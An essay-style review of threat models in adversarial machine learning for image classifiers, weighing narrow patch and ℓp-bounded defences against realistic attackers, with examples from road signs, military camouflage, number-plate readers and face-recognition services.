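A proof that covers attacks with one patch is still valid if real attackers use twenty, but it may be much less useful. Some researchers would build each defence for a restricted kind of attack, since no defence stops every kind. Others think a restriction is misleading unless real attackers have to obey it. Unrealistic restrictions are arguably still useful as a research tool, as long as nobody presents the results as evidence of security.

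### The case for tailored defences

PGD defeated every version of BlurNet, and Raju and Lipasti took this as a sign that no defence works against all attacks. They concluded that designers should tailor each defence to a restricted class of attacks. One set of failures can't establish that much, but there is a better argument for their advice. Someone standing at the roadside can't edit pixels, so defending against pixel edits may reduce accuracy for the sake of unnecessary protection. In their tests, the undefended classifier labelled 91% of ordinary signs correctly, BlurNet with the strong total-variation penalty 85.6%, and a network trained on ℓ∞-bounded attacks 77.9%. Those two defences resisted stickers about equally well.

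*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* reaches a similar view by considering what physical attacks have in common. Eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers look different, but both cover part of an object. The attacker also wants to avoid suspicion, which limits the size of the covered area but not its shape or position. A few stickers look like vandalism, while a poster over the whole sign would attract attention. The paper's training method simplifies the covered area to a rectangle. The paper calls ℓp-bounded attacks "not particularly useful" as a model of the main physical threats.

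A narrow model also makes proofs such as PatchCleanser's possible, and there is no comparable proof for physical attacks in general.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption about suspicion. How much of a sign an attacker can cover without raising suspicion depends on who is looking, and a poster that reproduces the sign with slightly altered colours might attract no attention.

### The case for starting with real attackers

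In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for products and services that somebody has a reason to attack, and asked what limits each attacker. Well over fifty defence papers had used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a small ℓp limit. Gilmer and colleagues found that real attackers face several kinds of limit, but they found no convincing case of one who needed the change to be invisible.

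| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The content must survive | Someone illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter, to viewers who don't mind cropping or a border |
| The input must not look suspicious | People on a banned list try to pass face-recognition cameras and guards who don't know their faces |
| The input must do a particular job | A spammer or malware author writes anything that gets through and still works |
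| Nothing | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| Nobody can tell the input from the original | No convincing example |

Gilmer and colleagues do not object to a threat model just because it is narrow. They praise an old spam filter designed to catch deliberate misspellings, because spammers commonly used them to evade filters. The filter still made mistakes. They ask researchers who choose a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic example of an attacker who would follow those rules.

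Many papers had used the altered stop sign to justify defences against tiny changes. But an attacker at a junction can do almost anything to the sign, so they have no reason to keep the change small. Stickers like those of Eykholt and colleagues are more plausible, but they still take far more skill than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. Knocking it down also works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway.

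This is a strong argument against studying tiny changes for the sake of road safety, but a weaker one against studying stickers. Human drivers notice a fallen sign, and somebody will probably report it, whereas a few stickers could stay up for months and affect only cars with a vulnerable classifier. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help an attacker avoid blame or prolong an attack, and deny only that an attacker has to be subtle.

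The attacker's motive is also doubtful. Carlini and colleagues use road signs as an example of a security threat, but add in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier will make a mistake. A defence that lowers accuracy on clean images, as BlurNet did, makes this attack more likely to succeed. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with this part. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. He seems to be right about road signs, since an attacker can choose where to put a sticker that works but can't choose which ordinary signs the classifier misreads.

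*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) extends the complaint about unrealistic rules to formal guarantees. It argues that research on certified robustness is poorly aligned with securing real models and may even harm security.

### Physical attacks outside research

Some people have strong reasons to fool a camera. The Defense Post (2024) reported on satellite images of Russian bombers and fighters with car tyres on their wings and fuselages. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* dates the first sightings to autumn 2023, after repeated Ukrainian drone attacks on the planes' base.

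Russian forces painted military vehicles in bold stripes to confuse AI-assisted drones, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Todd Humphreys of the lab said the stripes make a vehicle look unlike the images the drones' classifier was trained on. He expected any particular paint job to work only briefly, until the drones' developers retrained the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles.

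These accounts rest on outside experts' interpretation of what the Russian forces intended, and they give no success rates. They are still useful evidence about attackers' limits. The crews presumably can't edit the images inside an enemy's drone or missile, so they can only attack physically. But they don't need to keep their changes small or unobtrusive, and a defence against a patch covering 2% of the image would not be designed for an aircraft covered in tyres.

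### The case for toy problems

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls the ℓp-bounded attack a "toy game" and compares it to drosophila, the fruit fly that biologists study because it is convenient. Testing a classifier on altered images requires the right labels, and paying people to label every image is slow and expensive. The game avoids this work when the permitted change is too small to turn one object into another, because the original label still applies.

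The limit should therefore be as large as possible without changing the true label, even if a person would notice the change. Goodfellow illustrates this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. When the digit 1 was excluded, the closest two images of different digits under the ℓ∞ norm differed by 0.76 in at least one pixel. An attacker who may change each pixel by only 0.3 can't turn one of these images into the other.

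Fixed rules also let different groups work on the same problem and refute one another's claims. Carlini and colleagues argue that this work is useful even without a real attacker, because it can estimate how badly a system could fail by chance and measure how far machine vision falls short of human vision. They also think well-defined problems help researchers build strong defences.

Later experience gives this view some support. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that as researchers moved from small image changes to attacks on language models, their problems became less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. It also says that progress had been slow even on the toy problems. If researchers struggle to tell whether they have solved a simple problem, they will struggle more with one that is more realistic but vaguer.

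Patch attacks can serve as a toy problem too. A stop sign with a small sticker on it is still a stop sign, so the tester knows the right label, and the sticker's size sets a clear limit on the attack. A patch defence could therefore be valuable research even if every real vandal covered the sign with a bag instead.

The trouble is that the toy game did not lead where Goodfellow hoped. He had expected some simple idea to solve it and also to work on inputs outside the limit. Instead, the best results came from training directly on the attack used in the test, and the robustness did not extend to other attacks. He describes the game as irrelevant to most practical purposes. (Goodfellow helped to write both the paper by Gilmer and colleagues and the one by Carlini and colleagues, and it is quite consistent to value the game as research while rejecting it as a model of security.)

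### Does failure in the toy game imply failure elsewhere?

The toy game of ℓp-bounded attacks matters more if Carlini and colleagues are right that a model without ℓp robustness will almost certainly fail under realistic threat models too. Failing against ℓp-bounded attacks would then count against a physical-only defence, even if its designers never claimed to stop them.

If a realistic attacker can make every ℓp-bounded change, then by definition a defence that fails in the toy game also fails against that attacker. Anyone who can edit the file, for example, can use the attack that worked in the toy game. An attacker who has to print the change can't reproduce it exactly, so the claim that the defence would also fail against physical attacks needs evidence.

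The claim that models which fail against ℓp-bounded attacks also fail against realistic attackers could be about some of those attackers or all of them. A claim about some is almost impossible to refute, because someone can always propose another realistic attack. One model that fails against ℓp-bounded attacks but is robust under a realistic threat model would refute the claim about all of them.

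The face recognisers trained on adversarial rectangles resisted patches well but failed completely against faint changes to every pixel, so they look like a counterexample. The failure is conclusive, but the evidence that they resist patches is weaker. According to the paper's appendix, the testers used 27 photographs to design a patch that would work on many faces, tried to make the networks give one particular wrong name, and placed the patch at random. An attacker who designs a patch for one face, accepts any wrong name and chooses the best position has an easier task. The networks were trained against attacks of that kind and might well resist them, but this test did not check.

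PatchCleanser is a better counterexample, because it provably stops every single-patch attack of the permitted size on most ImageNet images. Its masks hide only part of the picture, so a faint change to the whole image should fool the ordinary classifier underneath about as easily as it fools an undefended one. A defence can therefore fail against ℓp-bounded attacks and still work against a single patch.

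Carlini and colleagues could reply that an attacker limited to one patch isn't realistic, and DorPatch supports them, since its scattered pattern defeated PatchCleanser in print. So the ambitious version of their claim is false if one patch counts as a realistic threat model. The modest version may well be true of every physical defence built so far.

Other results suggest that the two kinds of robustness are linked, but not reliably. Training on faint changes helped detectors resist adversarial clothing but made a face recogniser easier to fool with a small patch. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* reports that this training raised accuracy on road signs from 75.9% to 86.9% when a patch covered 5% of the image.

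The choice of norm also matters. Rectangle training improved robustness to ℓ0-bounded attacks on both tasks. These attacks can change a few pixels by any amount, so they resemble patches much more than ℓ∞-bounded attacks do.

If a defence against physical attacks fails under PGD, that is a reason to look for a printable pattern that exploits the same weakness, but it does not prove that one exists.

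### What confines the attacker

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says that a claim about an attack means little without a stated threat model, and another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), warns against comparing success rates across different threat models or goals. But an attacker doesn't have to stay within a limit just because a designer has stated it clearly.

Some limits on an attacker come from the system itself. If nobody outside can reach the link between the camera and the computer, attackers can't edit the images. Other limits depend on people. Guards would stop someone wearing a mask, for example, but that limit disappears when nobody is watching. A limit on patch size often has neither basis, because the designer chose it to make training or a proof practical.

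Assumptions about what an attacker doesn't know can also fail. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, because companies usually guard their models' parameters closely. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026), however, studies an attacker who has the weights and source code of a modern plate reader, which is plausible because the reader is open-source.

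### What it costs to switch

Even a real limit gives little protection if the attacker has another method that costs about the same. Suppose a successful attack is worth $V$ to the attacker, and method $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and costs $c_i$. A rational attacker chooses the method with the highest value of

$$p_iV-c_i$$

and gives up if none is positive. The defence is worth only as much as it lowers the best available value.

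For example, let $V$ be 100. A sticker costs 10 and works 80% of the time, so its expected profit is 70. A poster costs 15 and works 70% of the time, so its expected profit is 55. A defence that cuts the sticker's success rate to 5% turns its expected profit into a loss of 5. A test with stickers would show a large improvement, but the attacker can switch to posters, which reduces the expected profit only from 70 to 55 and the success rate only from 80% to 70%.

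Suppose that posters are impossible and the only alternative is breaking into the camera's network, which costs 60 and works half the time. The attacker would lose 10 on average, so the same defence against stickers would stop the attack altogether. Gilmer and colleagues make essentially this argument when they compare stickers with knocking down the sign.

If the contest continues, it also matters how quickly the defender can respond. Goodfellow observes that a defender who can train on the attacks after seeing them usually wins, while one who must act first faces an extremely hard problem. The drones' developers are in the easier position against the striped vehicles if they can collect pictures and retrain faster than the crews can repaint. The owner of a car that receives few software updates is much closer to the harder position.

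### Whether breadth costs accuracy

The BlurNet figures suggest that narrow defences reduce clean accuracy less, but not all other results agree. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* reports that rectangle training barely changed accuracy on clean faces (98.7% against 98.9% for ordinary training), while its broadly comparable ℓ∞ training lowered it to 90.6%. On road signs, the ℓ∞-trained network had the higher clean accuracy, at 97.0% against 92.5% for the rectangle-trained network that best resisted stickers.

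Neither method is broader than the other, because each trains on a different set of attacks. PBCAT, which trains on patches and faint changes together, is a better test of breadth. It lost less than one point of average precision on clean images. Training on more kinds of attack may reduce robustness more than clean accuracy, as Tramèr and Boneh found when they trained networks on several attacks.

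Goodfellow offers a way to decide whether any loss of accuracy is worthwhile. Let $L$ be the clean accuracy that a defence loses and $G$ the accuracy under attack that it gains. If all errors are equally serious, the defence pays for itself when the share of inputs under attack is greater than

$$q^*=\frac{L}{L+G}$$

For one ImageNet defence, he puts this share at 7.1%. For a faster version of rectangle training, $L$ is 2.9 points on road signs and $G$ is 59 points on signs with stickers, so the share is about 4.6%. The comparison is rough because the sticker test used only stop signs.

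Nobody expects vandals to alter one road sign in twenty. But if an error caused by an attack is $k$ times as harmful as an ordinary one, $G$ becomes $kG$ in the formula. If $k$ is 1,000, the defence is worthwhile if attackers alter about one sign in 20,000. Goodfellow adds that measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound on the true accuracy, so the true gain may be smaller. More vulnerable systems may also attract more attacks, which would favour the defence.

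### Whether success carries over

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the strongest ℓ∞ defence for MNIST, which many researchers had failed to break within its limit of 0.3. They ignored the limit and changed only background pixels, keeping a small distance from the ink so that the digit stayed readable. The defended network misclassified every digit. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a random straight line across the picture and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error.

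Defences built for a narrow threat model sometimes work outside it. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* cites work on malware in which ℓp-based defences also resisted realistic attacks. Because the outcome depends so much on the task, Gilmer and colleagues suggest leaving whole families of changes out of training and then testing the defence on them. This can't replace an adaptive attack, but it shows whether the defence works against anything beyond the attack used in training.

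### A roadside camera with a sealed feed

Suppose a camera reads number plates and sends its pictures over a link that no outsider can reach. A driver can change the car but not the image file. The limit to physical attacks comes from the system itself, and the driver would find it hard to get around. PGD on image files would not refute a claim about this camera, but the designer should still check whether a faint pattern printed across a plate could have the same effect.

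A claim that covers only patches would be much too narrow. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a driver can also use a spray that overexposes the number plate in photographs, a retractable cover or fake mud. If a person checks doubtful pictures, an adversarial plate achieves little, because a misreading only sends the picture to that person, who can still read the number. The spray and the mud hide the number from people too.

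*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* describes an attacker who is harder to dismiss. The researchers wanted a rim that prevents a plate reader from reading the plate correctly or makes it output a number the attacker chose. They required the attack to be simple and street-legal, reasoning that police may struggle to stop something that breaks no clear law. A human reviewer may also never see a plausible wrong number, particularly if the camera only checks plates against a list of stolen cars.

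A rim runs round the whole plate, so a proof for one small square patch wouldn't cover it. A driver can switch from a rim to mud for almost nothing, so the designer needs to consider everything a driver can cheaply do to a car, but has little reason to give up accuracy for protection against edited files. Accuracy is especially important because nearly all drivers are honest. If the camera reads 100,000 plates a day, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 extra errors, perhaps to catch a few dozen cheats.

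The limit holds only while the seal is in place. If the operator later lets drivers upload their own photographs to contest a fine, and the same software reads them, the original claim does not cover attacks made through those uploads.

### A face-recognition service that accepts uploads

An online service that accepts image files lets an attacker control every pixel. The attacker can make any ℓp-bounded change, so a defence that fails in the toy game also fails in practice, unless the attacker lacks the knowledge to find a successful change or the service alters the file enough to destroy that change. Editing a file is also cheaper than printing a pair of glasses. A face recogniser trained on rectangles might resist physical attacks as claimed and still give this service almost no protection.

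An ℓ∞ defence isn't enough either. In the tests on faces, the network trained on changes of up to 16 out of 255 kept 73.6% accuracy when the attacker used a limit of 8, but 36.0% at 16. An attacker submitting images through an upload page can use the higher limit.

The attacker may not need an adversarial example. Someone who wants to impersonate a user can upload a photograph of that user, and a banned person who wants a new account can upload a picture of somebody else. Making the classifier more robust to altered pixels would not stop either of them.

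Robustness matters more when the attacker has to preserve the picture's content. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone trying to get compromising pictures of a particular person past an automatic filter. The victim must remain recognisable, but the attacker can crop the picture, add a border or change the background as much as they like. Neither a patch limit nor a small ℓp limit describes what this attacker can do. The service can still restrict the number of attempts, for example by banning an account after its first prohibited picture, and let users report what the filter misses.

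For identity checks, the service could refuse uploads and require a live picture from the user's phone. This would bring the service closer to the sealed camera, but only if it can tell a live camera from a video that the attacker feeds into the app. Gilmer and colleagues note that Apple's Face ID uses a depth map as well as an ordinary picture, which makes some attacks harder.
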